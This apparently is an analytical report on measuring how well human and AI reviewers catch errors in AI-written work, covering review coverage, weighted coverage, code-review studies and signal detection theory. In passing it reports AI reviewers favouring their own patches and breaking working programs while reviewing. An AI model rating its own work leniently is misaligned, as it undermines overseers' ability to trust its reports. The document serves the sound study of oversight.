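# Weighting review coverage of AI work by the probability of catching errors

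## What the share of AI work reviewed counts

Review coverage is the share of outputs recorded as reviewed, whatever the quality of the review. The measure comes from software engineering, where teams count the code changes that a second person looked at, and it is a natural figure to quote for work delegated to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that engineers approve Google's AI-written code. Review coverage would be the same whether those engineers read every line or only pressed a button. An alternative, weighted coverage, weights each output by the probability that its review would catch an error in it. No published standard seems to define this measure, though its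 parts are well established.

An output is a unit of delegated work that somebody could accept or reject separately, such as a code change, a translated page, or a legal memo. In a review, a person inspects an output and decides whether to accept it. Most of the evidence comes from software, because code-hosting sites keep logs. The unit there is the pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject.

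Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 outputs from an AI system, 100 of which contain an error. Each team records a review of 900 outputs, for 90% coverage, and those outputs include 90 of the errors. The first team's reviewers spend about ten seconds on each output and notice one error in ten, so they catch 9. The second team's reviewers spend twenty minutes on each and notice seven in ten, so they catch 63. These numbers are invented, but the definition of coverage allows them. A third team that reviewed only half of its outputs, but as carefully as the second team, would catch 35 errors, nearly four times as many as the first team, with only 50% coverage.

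These teams differ in three quantities. Detection probability is the chance that a given reviewer, spending a given time, flags an error that is present. It is 0.1 on the first team and 0.7 on the second. Time per item is how long a reviewer spends inspecting one output, excluding time the output waited in a queue. Escaped errors are the errors still present after review. The first team has 91 and the second has 37, and on each team only 10 of those were in outputs that nobody opened. If the first team raised its coverage to 100% and changed nothing else, it would catch one more error.

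### Coverage and defects in open-source projects

If review coverage were a good guide to what reviewers catch, well-covered code would ship with fewer defects. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications; VTK, a toolkit for 3D graphics; and ITK, a toolkit for image analysis. All three used Gerrit, a review tool that adds an identifier to each accepted change, so the researchers could match changes to reviews. They dropped two other projects, Android and LibreOffice, because they could link only 2% and 14% of the changes to a review.

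For each component, meaning a directory of code, they counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release, a rough stand-in for escaped errors. They then fitted a linear regression to explain this count using the share of the component's changes that were reviewed and other factors known to be associated with defects: size, complexity, earlier defects, the amount of recent change, and the number of people who had edited the code. To see whether review coverage mattered, they removed it from the model and checked whether the fit became significantly worse.

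Lower review coverage was significantly associated with more post-release defects in two of the four releases the researchers studied, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK 5.10.0. They predicted at least one post-release defect in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component if its coverage fell below 60%, and in a typical VTK component if its coverage fell below 29%. They rounded fractional predictions up, so these are worst-case thresholds. The association was not significant in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK 4.3.0.

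Full coverage also didn't prevent all defects. In Qt 5.0.0, 1,201 of 1,339 components had every change reviewed, and 222 of those (18%) still had post-release defects, compared with 23% of the components with incomplete coverage. In Qt 5.1.0 the raw difference was much larger, 11% against 35%, but that is one of the two releases where coverage was no longer statistically significant once the regression controlled for the other variables.

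McIntosh and colleagues suspected that the missing factor was participation, or how much reviewers involved themselves. They kept only the components with complete coverage, which removed VTK from the analysis because only 8 of its 170 components qualified. In the remaining components, they measured three signs of low participation: the share of changes that only their own author approved, the share that went through without a comment from any teammate, and the share that reviewers approved hastily.

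McIntosh and colleagues call a review hasty if it approves code faster than 200 lines per hour, measured from when the author uploads the change to when it is approved. A 400-line change approved ninety minutes after upload is therefore hasty, but one that waits three days and then gets ten seconds of attention is not. They acknowledge that reviewers do not record how long they spend, so the measure catches only the reviews that must have been rushed and gives a lower bound.

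Undiscussed changes were associated with more defects in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was associated with more defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and haste only in Qt 5.1.0. The largest estimated increase was five additional defects per component, in Qt 5.0.0 components where authors alone had approved at least 84% of the changes.

Later work weakened the argument for replacing coverage with participation. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, refitted models of this kind to the Qt data and then to Google Chrome, a project that requires a review of every change. The participation measures that mattered varied with the release and with which of several overlapping variables the analyst had removed beforehand. Leaving out every review measure lowered the adjusted share of variation explained only from 0.62 to 0.61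 for Qt 5.0 and from 0.66 to 0.64 for Qt 5.1. A further analysis suggested that this was because changes without discussion tended to fall in files that already had many defects, and earlier defects predict later ones.

Krutauz and colleagues tested participation, not coverage, so their results don't change the 2014 finding of a modest and inconsistent association between coverage and defects. Reviewers may still catch errors despite that weak association, because the number of defects in a released component depends on how many errors its developers introduced, how many reviewers removed and how many users later noticed. Nobody in these projects knew how many errors were introduced, and without that number a regression on defect counts provides little information about detection probability.

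### Review of AI-written code

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to question AI developers' staff about the work they sign off. They also measured how open-source AI projects review code, using 2,135 GitHub repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, when their methods for detecting AI-written code found none. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author submitted a review within eight weeks.

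The reviewed share stayed near 80% for pull requests without detected AI use. It was usually lower for those with detected AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. These pooled rates count every pull request once, so the busiest repositories dominate. The gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of active contributors. In June 2026, the pooled rates were 71.2% with AI and 78.8% without, and the weighted rates were 78.1% and 78.2%. So the gap probably comes more from a few high-volume repositories than from a general reluctance to review AI code.

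Review was much less common for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Humans reviewed about 20% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026. The accounts' share of all merged pull requests had grown from 4.7% to 15.2%. But the researchers defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not check how much of this code came from AI.

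Reviewers left fewer comments per changed line even where review coverage held steady. In early 2024 they left 3.96 inline comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 they left 1.82 on pull requests without detected AI use (46% of the earlier level) and 1.44 on those with it (36%).

Much of that drop comes from larger changes. The counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. This might be harmless if the extra lines are mostly generated files, which the line counts include, or if automated tools now make the small remarks that people used to make. Reviewers might also be skimming. Comment counts can't distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer who reads 600 lines closely and finds nothing wrong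 may leave no comments, just like one who barely reads them.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues report far less human review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). They analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and only AI agents reviewed another 22.6%. People took part in the remaining 15.9%, but not all of their comments show that they examined the code. About 28% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, and the category the researchers label human review includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

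Developers don't seem to review AI work less often than human work. In repositories that had both agent and human authors, Duma and colleagues found human participation in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. Agent-written requests were slightly less likely to have no recorded review, 28.9% against 34.5%.

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked 2,860 repositories. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the steady 14% for human-written ones. Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, the no-review rate for agents' work was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written pull requests, the rates ranged only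 from 8% to 14%.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the pattern as triage, with maintainers skipping work they consider low-risk. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if they judge the risks correctly. But tests are an odd thing to skip, because a test that wrongly passes can hide errors in code that somebody did review. Coverage doesn't reflect this risk, since it counts an unreviewed test the same as an unreviewed spelling fix.

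### Why the rates disagree

The three analyses give very different answers to what sounds like one question.

| Source | Pull requests counted | What counts as human review | AI-written requests without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged; AI organisations; June 2026 | A review by a human other than the author, with or without comments | 29% |
| Duma and colleagues | Merged, rejected and still open; repositories with 100 or more stars | At least one human review comment | 84% |
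| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged; repositories with 10 or more stars and both kinds of author; February 2026 | Any human in the review thread, including the person who invoked the agent | About 12% |

The treatment of silent approvals probably explains much of the gap between the two papers' figures. Bodkin and colleagues count an approval without comments as a review. Duma and colleagues class a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because their records don't distinguish a silent approval from no review. In the data of Bodkin and colleagues, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests outside the fleet accounts had an inline comment from a human. If they had required such a comment, their reviewed share would have fallen from 80% to roughly a quarter, which is not far from the 30% participation that Duma and colleagues found in repositories with both kinds of author.

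The samples differ as well. Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan first assembled in mid-2025 by searching GitHub for the branch names, account names and message text that coding agents leave behind (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the same 33,596 pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports a median decision time of under one hour for Codex requests. It also reports that 21.6% of the whole sample closed without merging and 6.9% was still open, so some of the "unreviewed" items had not been merged into any code.

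A request that closes quickly can't have been reviewed for long. In the first version of AIDev, Li and colleagues found that half of the accepted Codex requests closed within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for accepted human-written ones. No reviewer can have spent more than 18 minutes on any request in that faster half before accepting it, and the logs don't record how much less they spent.

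Coverage also depends on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then checks the result could be considered an independent reviewer of the agent's work or an author rereading their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that, averaged over projects and over their whole study window, 34.5% of agent-written pull requests had no human review, 40.1% were reviewed only by the developer who invoked the agent, and 25.4% were reviewed by somebody else. Coverage is therefore about 65% if that developer counts as a reviewer and about 25% if not. Someone other than the author reviewed 48% of human-written pull requests, so agents' work gets either more independent review than people's work or about half as much, depending on the definition.

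The 34.5% also seems inconsistent with the 12% in the table, though both come from the same repositories. The 12% pools all the pull requests from one late month, while the 34.5% gives each project equal weight and includes the early months, when most agent-written code was merged without review.

A stricter definition would count work as reviewed only if a human visibly affected the result. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent-written pull requests. Of these, 15.4% showed either a round of feedback or changes that a reviewer made directly, and 79.1% showed neither. This definition comes closer to measuring attention, but it undercounts review because it excludes cases where a careful reviewer correctly finds nothing to change.

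An organisation could choose whichever of these definitions makes it look best and still report the result honestly. Agreeing on a single definition would make the figures comparable, but a ten-second approval would still count as much as a twenty-minute inspection. An alternative count would credit each review only for the errors it would catch.

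## Weighting each review by the chance of catching an error

Weighted coverage is an average over all outputs. Each output gets a detection probability, p, which is 0 if nobody reviewed it. Each output also gets a weight, w, for how much it should count. Then:

weighted coverage = sum of (w × p) ÷ sum of w

With equal weights and p = 1 for every reviewed output, this formula gives ordinary review coverage. So anyone who treats review coverage as the share of errors caught assumes that every review catches every error in the output.

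Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, all with equal weight. Reviewers check 400 of them carefully (p = 0.6), skim 500 (p = 0.1) and leave 100 unopened. Review coverage is 90%, but weighted coverage is only (400 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.1 + 100 × 0) ÷ 1,000, or 29%.

If 50 of the outputs contain an error, spread evenly, then 20 of the errors are in the carefully checked outputs, 25 in the skimmed ones and 5 in the unopened ones. On average, the reviewers catch 12 of the 20 and 2.5 of the 25, for a total of 14.5, or 29% of all the errors. In practice, the chances of catching an error, 0.6 and 0.1, would be estimates, so the 29% would need a margin of error.

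### What detection probability depends on

The value of p depends on the reviewer, the time spent and the error class, which is a group of errors similar in kind and difficulty. Nobody knows in advance which class of error an output contains, so p has to be averaged over the classes, weighted by how common each is in that type of work. If a reviewer catches 90% of typing slips and 20% of logic errors, p is 0.76 when 80% of errors are slips and the rest are logic errors, and 0.34 when those shares are reversed.

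*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found large differences of this kind among AI reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors of different types in each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing features. Its hit rate across all five types was 38%. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags, and it serves as the estimate of p. On a queue where every error was a missing feature, GPT-5.4's hit rate would presumably have been close to 21%.

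Whether a review catches an error can depend more on the error than on the reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 AI-written patches to Django, a web framework. Each model reviewed them at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The share of wrong patches rejected ranged from 22% (Haiku at low effort) to 55% (Opus at high effort). But differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the choice of model and effort explained only 5%.

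An AI reviewer's p also depends on its instructions. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, added one sentence to an AI auditor's rulebook, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10, though it may also have flagged more sound ones. A vendor's published hit rate for an AI reviewer is therefore a poor guide to its p on another organisation's work.

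Somebody also has to fix the errors that reviewers flag. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight in which error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Multiplying p by the chance that a flagged error gets corrected accounts for the last factor. If developers correct 80% of flagged errors, the 29% in the example falls to 23.2%, and the expected number of errors removed falls from 14.5 to 11.6.

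This factor can be well below 1. Across all models and settings in the Django experiment, reviewers named the defect in 257 of 495 reviews of wrong patches, but they rejected the patch in only 146 of those 257 (57%) and accepted it in the other 111. Some of these acceptances may be defensible, because Shen and colleagues report that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Language models made these classifications and no person checked them. Still, an organisation would get a very different p depending on whether it counts any comment that describes the defect as a flag, or only a refusal to accept the patch.

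A single benchmark can also measure detection and correction together. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes one built from 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in open-source projects. Each AI review tool comments on the code, a separate coding agent revises the code using those comments, and an automated test then checks whether the original problem is gone. The four tools scored between 20% and 32%.

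Neither factor accounts for errors that the review introduces. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's drafts. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 of the 10 that were failing, which would count as weighted coverage of 30%. But it also broke 13 that worked, so the number of failing programs rose from 10 to 20. An organisation whose reviewers edit the work should separately report the errors they introduce.

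### Choosing the weights

In the first example, weighted coverage matched the share of errors caught, 29%, because the errors were spread evenly. Suppose the carefully checked outputs have an error rate of 2% and the other two groups have 7%. There are still 50 errors (8, 35 and 7), but the reviewers now catch only 4.8 + 3.5 = 8.3 of them, or 16.6%. Weighted coverage with equal weights is still 29%.

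This could easily happen, for instance if reviewers read short, simple changes closely and skim the long ones. Good triage has the opposite effect. If the carefully checked outputs have an error rate of 8% and the rest have 3%, there are again 50 errors, and the same reviewers catch 20.7 of them, or 41%.

Weighting each output by the number of errors it is expected to contain gives the expected share of errors caught in all of these cases. The weighted average is then the expected number of errors caught divided by the expected number present. Equal weights give the same answer only if error rates and detection probabilities are uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise, the error-weighted average differs from the equal-weight average by the covariance between error rate and detection probability, divided by the average error rate. In the 2% and 7% case, this difference is −0.0062 ÷ 0.05, or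 −12.4 percentage points, so the equal-weight average is 29% and the error-weighted average is 16.6%.

In practice, nobody knows the true error rates, and an organisation's own records can be badly misleading. In the same case, the records would show 4.8 errors in the 400 carefully checked outputs (1.2%), 3.5 in the 500 skimmed ones (0.7%) and none in the unopened ones. The carefully checked group is the safest but looks the riskiest, because its reviewers found a larger share of its errors. If the organisation used these recorded rates as weights, it would calculate a weighted coverage of 39%, more than twice the true 16.6%.

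Dividing each recorded rate by that group's p recovers the true 2% and 7%. But this doesn't work for unopened outputs, where p is zero, so somebody would have to check a sample of those carefully.

Some errors do more harm than others, so an organisation might prefer to weight by harm. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which suggests multiplying each output's expected errors by the harm each error would do. Suppose the carefully checked outputs are payment code, where an error does ten times as much harm as elsewhere. The three groups then have weights of 80, 35 and 7, and weighted coverage is 51.5 ÷ 122, or 42%. The reviewers catch 16.6% of the errors but avert 42% of the expected harm, assuming that every error they catch is corrected.

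The harm-weighted figure is arguably closer to what people care about, but it is easier to manipulate. An organisation could raise it without reviewing more by rating the work it already checks well as the most dangerous. Fixing the weights before measuring p would help, as would publishing the error-weighted figure next to the harm-weighted one.

None of these versions depends on how many errors the AI makes. If every error rate in the example were ten times as high, the factor of ten would cancel and weighted coverage would still be 16.6%, but escaped errors would rise from about 42 to about 417. In the programming experiment, Codex's drafts failed on 33 of the 116 problems, and Claude's review fixed 26 of those, or 79%. The review also broke five working drafts, so 12 programs still failed. Claude's own drafts failed on 10 problems without any review. A manager who compared the two on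 weighted coverage would choose the reviewed Codex drafts, at 79% against 0%, and end up with 12 failures instead of 10.

### Adding a second reviewer

Many outputs get more than one review. Duma and colleagues found that AI agents also reviewed about three quarters of the AI-written pull requests in which people took part. Calculating weighted coverage for outputs with several reviews requires the probability that at least one reviewer catches the error.

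Two reviewers let an error through only if both miss it. If they catch it with probabilities p1 and p2 and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Their combined detection probability is therefore 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which is 0.8 when p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.5.

Two reviewers who never talk to each other can still fail to be independent, because some errors are harder for both of them to catch. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each reviewer catches them with probability 0.9, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer catches them with probability 0.1. Each reviewer then catches 50% of errors overall, and the formula predicts that together they catch 75%. They actually catch 99% of the easy errors and 19% of the hard ones, which averages to 59%, so the second reviewer adds 9 percentage points instead of 25.

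The formula works within each group of errors but not for the two groups combined, because an error that one reviewer missed is probably a hard one. So the combined probability should be calculated separately for each error class and then averaged. The result will usually still be too high, since some errors within a class are harder than others. Reviewers with opposite strengths can do better than the formula predicts. If one catches 90% of legal errors and 10% of arithmetic errors, and the other does the reverse, together they catch 91% of each kind.

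The formula also requires the organisation to act on a flag from any single reviewer. If it acts only when both reviewers flag an error, the chance of catching the error falls from 0.8 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even if their misses are independent. A majority vote can also discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 AI models answered correctly on 98.4% of its questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Acting on every flag avoids this problem but means dealing with every reviewer's false alarms.

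If an AI reviewer with p = 0.5 also checked all 1,000 equally weighted outputs in the earlier example, and its misses were independent of the human reviewers', weighted coverage would rise from 29% to 64.5%. If the weaker reviewer of each output caught only errors that the stronger one also caught, coverage would rise to 54%. Most of the gain comes from outputs that people skimmed or never opened, where human reviewers would have caught few of the errors the AI reviewer catches.

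So in this case the AI's own p matters more than the overlap. With p = 0.11, about what Dong found for a single reading by one AI auditor, weighted coverage would reach only about 37% even with independent misses. That auditor was looking for faults in programs that had already passed their visible tests, so the faults were probably harder to catch than average. An organisation could truthfully cite either value of p for an AI reviewer, and citing the higher one would nearly double its weighted coverage.

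### Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors

Several experiments from 2026 recorded what AI reviewers caught separately and together. The table's prediction for independent misses comes from applying the formula above to the individual hit rates.

| Source | Reviewers combined | Each alone | Together, if independent | Together, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 (medium effort) and Haiku 5.5 (high effort) | 53%, 49% | 76% | 62% |
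| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 37%, 43% | 64% | 57% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Four AI review tools | 20% to 32% | 69% | 41% |
| Dong, program faults | One AI auditor, eight readings | 11% per reading | 60% | 30% |
| Dong, data faults | AI auditor and rule-based validator | 46%, 66% | 82% | 80% |

Every combination of AI reviewers fell 7 to 30 percentage points short of what independence would predict. The largest shortfall came from repeating one model. A repeat may add nothing, since none of the verdicts changed when Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort.

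The rule-based validator was close to independent. It is ordinary code that checks data against the documented format, so it has little reason to fail on the same items as a language model. Dong also tested scientific reports in which some numbers were wrong. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own data files, but none of the 25 in which somebody had falsified both the report and the data so that they agreed. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, so together they caught 72 of the 74.

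Reviewers can fall short of independence just because some errors are harder to catch than others, so the shortfalls don't prove that AI models have blind spots of their own. This happened in the example with easy and hard errors, and it would probably happen with two people as well. Some of the shared misses may also not be errors. In Dong's study, three families of AI auditor all missed the same 57 faulty programs, but two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the specification didn't settle what the program should do.

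*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) provides some direct evidence that AI reviewers share gaps in knowledge. Zietsman planted bugs that broke the conventions of specialised fields and had each of four AI reviewers check every bug five times. One bug violated a medical coding rule about which codes can be the main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it every time. Another swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it in all five runs, but the other three never did, and Claude's reviews stated each time that the swapped values were the correct rule. Because Zietsman used only five bugs and chose them to be obscure, the results show that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

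*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models and found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate pairs were more likely to give the same answer. If that also holds for reviewing, then as models improve, each reviewer will catch more errors, but a second reviewer will add less than the formula predicts.

An AI reviewer may also miss errors that the same model made as author, but the evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, where Claude wrote the material and planted the errors, one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 57% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 43%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Song's results also depend on an automated matcher that could credit a reviewer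 for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

Dong replaced the auditor with a stronger model from the same vendor as the program's author. Over eight readings, the replacement blocked 26 percentage points fewer of the faulty programs than the original auditor did, but it also blocked fewer of the sound ones (3% against 16%). When Dong counted every finding, including those rated too minor to block a program, the replacement flagged more of the faulty programs (59% against 35%). It apparently detected many problems but blocked programs for them less readily, though the two models also ran with different sampling settings.

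In Xiang and colleagues' programming experiment, Codex fixed 21 of its own 33 failing drafts, while Claude fixed 26 of them. Each model fixed three of Claude's 10 failing drafts. In a separate experiment on ratings, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that a model tends to give a patch a higher correctness score when it is the model's own work than when the same patch is credited to a different model. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys the research on such self-preference and describes the effect as real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. Using a different model for review seems sensible, but it doesn't justify assuming independence.

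### Comparing AI reviewers with people

The overlap between AI reviewers and people matters more for weighted coverage, since people do the reviewing that organisations report. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Both people and AI reviewed 139 pull requests with AI-written instruction files, and in 109 of them (78%) a person raised a valid concern that the AI had missed.

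AI and human reviewers tended to look for different things. Formatting and structure made up 19% of the AI reviewers' concerns and about 3% of the human reviewers', while people were much more likely to point out that something was missing. Yang and colleagues then asked three AI agents to review 446 of the pull requests again, with access to the whole project. Each agent recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human concerns, and together they recovered 6.9%. They recovered none of the 38 concerns about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. This is worrying if the author is an AI, because invented references are a typical AI error.

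Instruction files are probably an unusually hard case, since they have no tests and many of the concerns people raised were about whether a rule was worth having. In ordinary code, AI reviewers catch a larger share of the issues that people find. The four tools in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* caught 20% to 32% of them. They did best on functional errors and unusual inputs, and worst on design and documentation. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that none detected more than 31% of the issues people had flagged.

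These figures don't show how much an AI reviewer would add to a human one. If people catch an error with probability p, adding an AI reviewer raises the probability to p + (1 − p) × a, where a is the AI's hit rate on the errors that people miss. These benchmarks can't measure a because they all use human comments as the answer key, so they include only problems that people caught.

The value of a is probably above zero. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of human reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the many extra issues it raised were meaningful. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, two people judged 77 comments useful in a sample of 92 AI comments from six pull requests. But a useful comment doesn't always identify an error, and these counts leave out anything that both the people and the AI missed.

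Estimating *a* requires people and the AI to review the same items, which must contain errors already known independently of either reviewer. Until an organisation has done this, the cautious choice is to assign an output with two reviews only the higher of the two detection probabilities. In the 1,000-output example, that means reporting 54% instead of 64.5%.

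## Telling sensitivity apart from readiness to flag

A reviewer's hit rate depends on how well the reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones and on how readily the reviewer flags outputs. The stronger AI auditor in Dong's study, for example, apparently blocked fewer faulty programs because it blocked less readily. Signal detection theory separates these two influences.

### Evidence, criterion and sensitivity

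The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of an error. Faulty outputs give more on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound outputs look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. A graph of how often each amount occurs in sound and faulty outputs would show two overlapping curves, with the curve for faulty outputs further to the right.

A reviewer's criterion is how much evidence of an error they need before flagging an output. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. Two rates describe all four outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. A reviewer who lowers the criterion raises both rates.

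Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The simplest version of the theory assumes that both curves are normal, or bell-shaped, and equally wide. Suppose the curve for sound outputs is centred at 0, the curve for faulty outputs is centred at d′, and the criterion is at t. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A share F of the sound outputs lies above t, so z(F) = −t. A share H of the faulty outputs lies above t, so z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes t, and adding them gives its position:

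d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The second formula simplifies to c = t − d′/2, how far the criterion lies above the midpoint between the two curves. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c flags readily. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how an accuracy score can mislead. In a test of memory for faces, one person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their average accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The second person's memory is just as good, but they say "old" more readily.

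Perfect scores need a correction, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. One standard correction replaces a hit rate of 1 with (N − 0.5) ÷ N, where N is the number of faulty items in the test, so a reviewer who catches all 25 errors gets a hit rate of 0.98. The corrected d′ depends on the length of the test. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a perfect score on 25 errors gives a d′ of 3.3, and a perfect score on 250 errors gives 4.2.

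The assumption of equally wide curves can also fail. Faulty outputs may well vary more than sound ones, since some errors are glaring and others are almost invisible. Suppose the curve for faulty outputs is centred at 2 and is one and a half times as wide as the curve for sound outputs. A reviewer with a criterion of 0 would have a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 50%, and the formula would give a d′ of 1.33. If the same reviewer moved the criterion to 2, the rates would be 50% and 2.3%, and the calculated d′ would rise to 2, even though the reviewer had only become more reluctant to flag outputs and no better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

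Detecting this problem requires more than one pair of rates. Asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision provides more pairs, because each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion with its own rates. Plotting H against F for these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Wixted recommends the area under this curve as a measure of discrimination that needs few assumptions about how the evidence is distributed.

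### Which number the formula should use

The table shows four invented reviewers, each of whom checks the same 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Errors caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 40 | 190 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 25 | 38 |
| Flags 80% at random | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.84 | 40 | 760 |
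| Flags everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | Depends on correction | Depends on correction | 50 | 950 |

The balanced and cautious reviewers are about equally good at telling errors from correct work, but their weights in the formula for weighted coverage would be 0.80 and 0.50. If the cautious reviewer moved the criterion for flagging to the midpoint, their hit rate would rise to 81% and their false alarm rate to 19%, almost the same as the balanced reviewer's.

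The formula should still use the hit rate. Weighted coverage estimates the share of errors that reviews catch, and the cautious reviewer misses half of them. Someone who receives one of those faulty outputs doesn't benefit from the fact that the reviewer could have caught the error with a different criterion. One could convert d′ into a hit rate at a common false alarm rate. At 10%, for instance, the balanced reviewer would catch 66% of errors and the cautious one 68%. This compares the two reviewers fairly, but the resulting hit rates are hypothetical and don't describe the reviews that were actually done.

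Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are more useful for deciding how to fix a low hit rate. If d′ is low, the organisation probably needs a more knowledgeable reviewer, better tools or more time. If c is high, asking the reviewer to flag more readily might be enough.

The hit rate alone is flawed because a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. A reviewer who flags 80% of outputs without reading them gets the same score as the balanced reviewer. Any report of weighted coverage therefore has to include the false alarm rate, particularly if the figure is public and the organisation has a reason to inflate it. The two rates together also show how many more false alarms come with catching more errors. The balanced reviewer catches 15 more errors than the cautious one but flags 152 more sound outputs, or about ten additional false alarms for each additional error.

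False alarms also increase when an organisation adds reviewers and acts on every flag. If the balanced and cautious reviewers both checked every output and their decisions were independent, together they would catch 90% of the errors and flag 23% of the sound outputs.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires some outputs that are known to be sound. Wixted notes that researchers often test people on only one kind of item, in which case a good memory looks the same as a habit of saying "yes". Similarly, if a test of reviewers contains only faulty outputs, skill at finding errors looks the same as a habit of flagging. But it can be hard to establish that an AI's output is sound. If an output counted as sound contains an error that nobody has noticed, a reviewer who finds the error is wrongly marked as raising a false alarm.

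### Human oversight as a detection task

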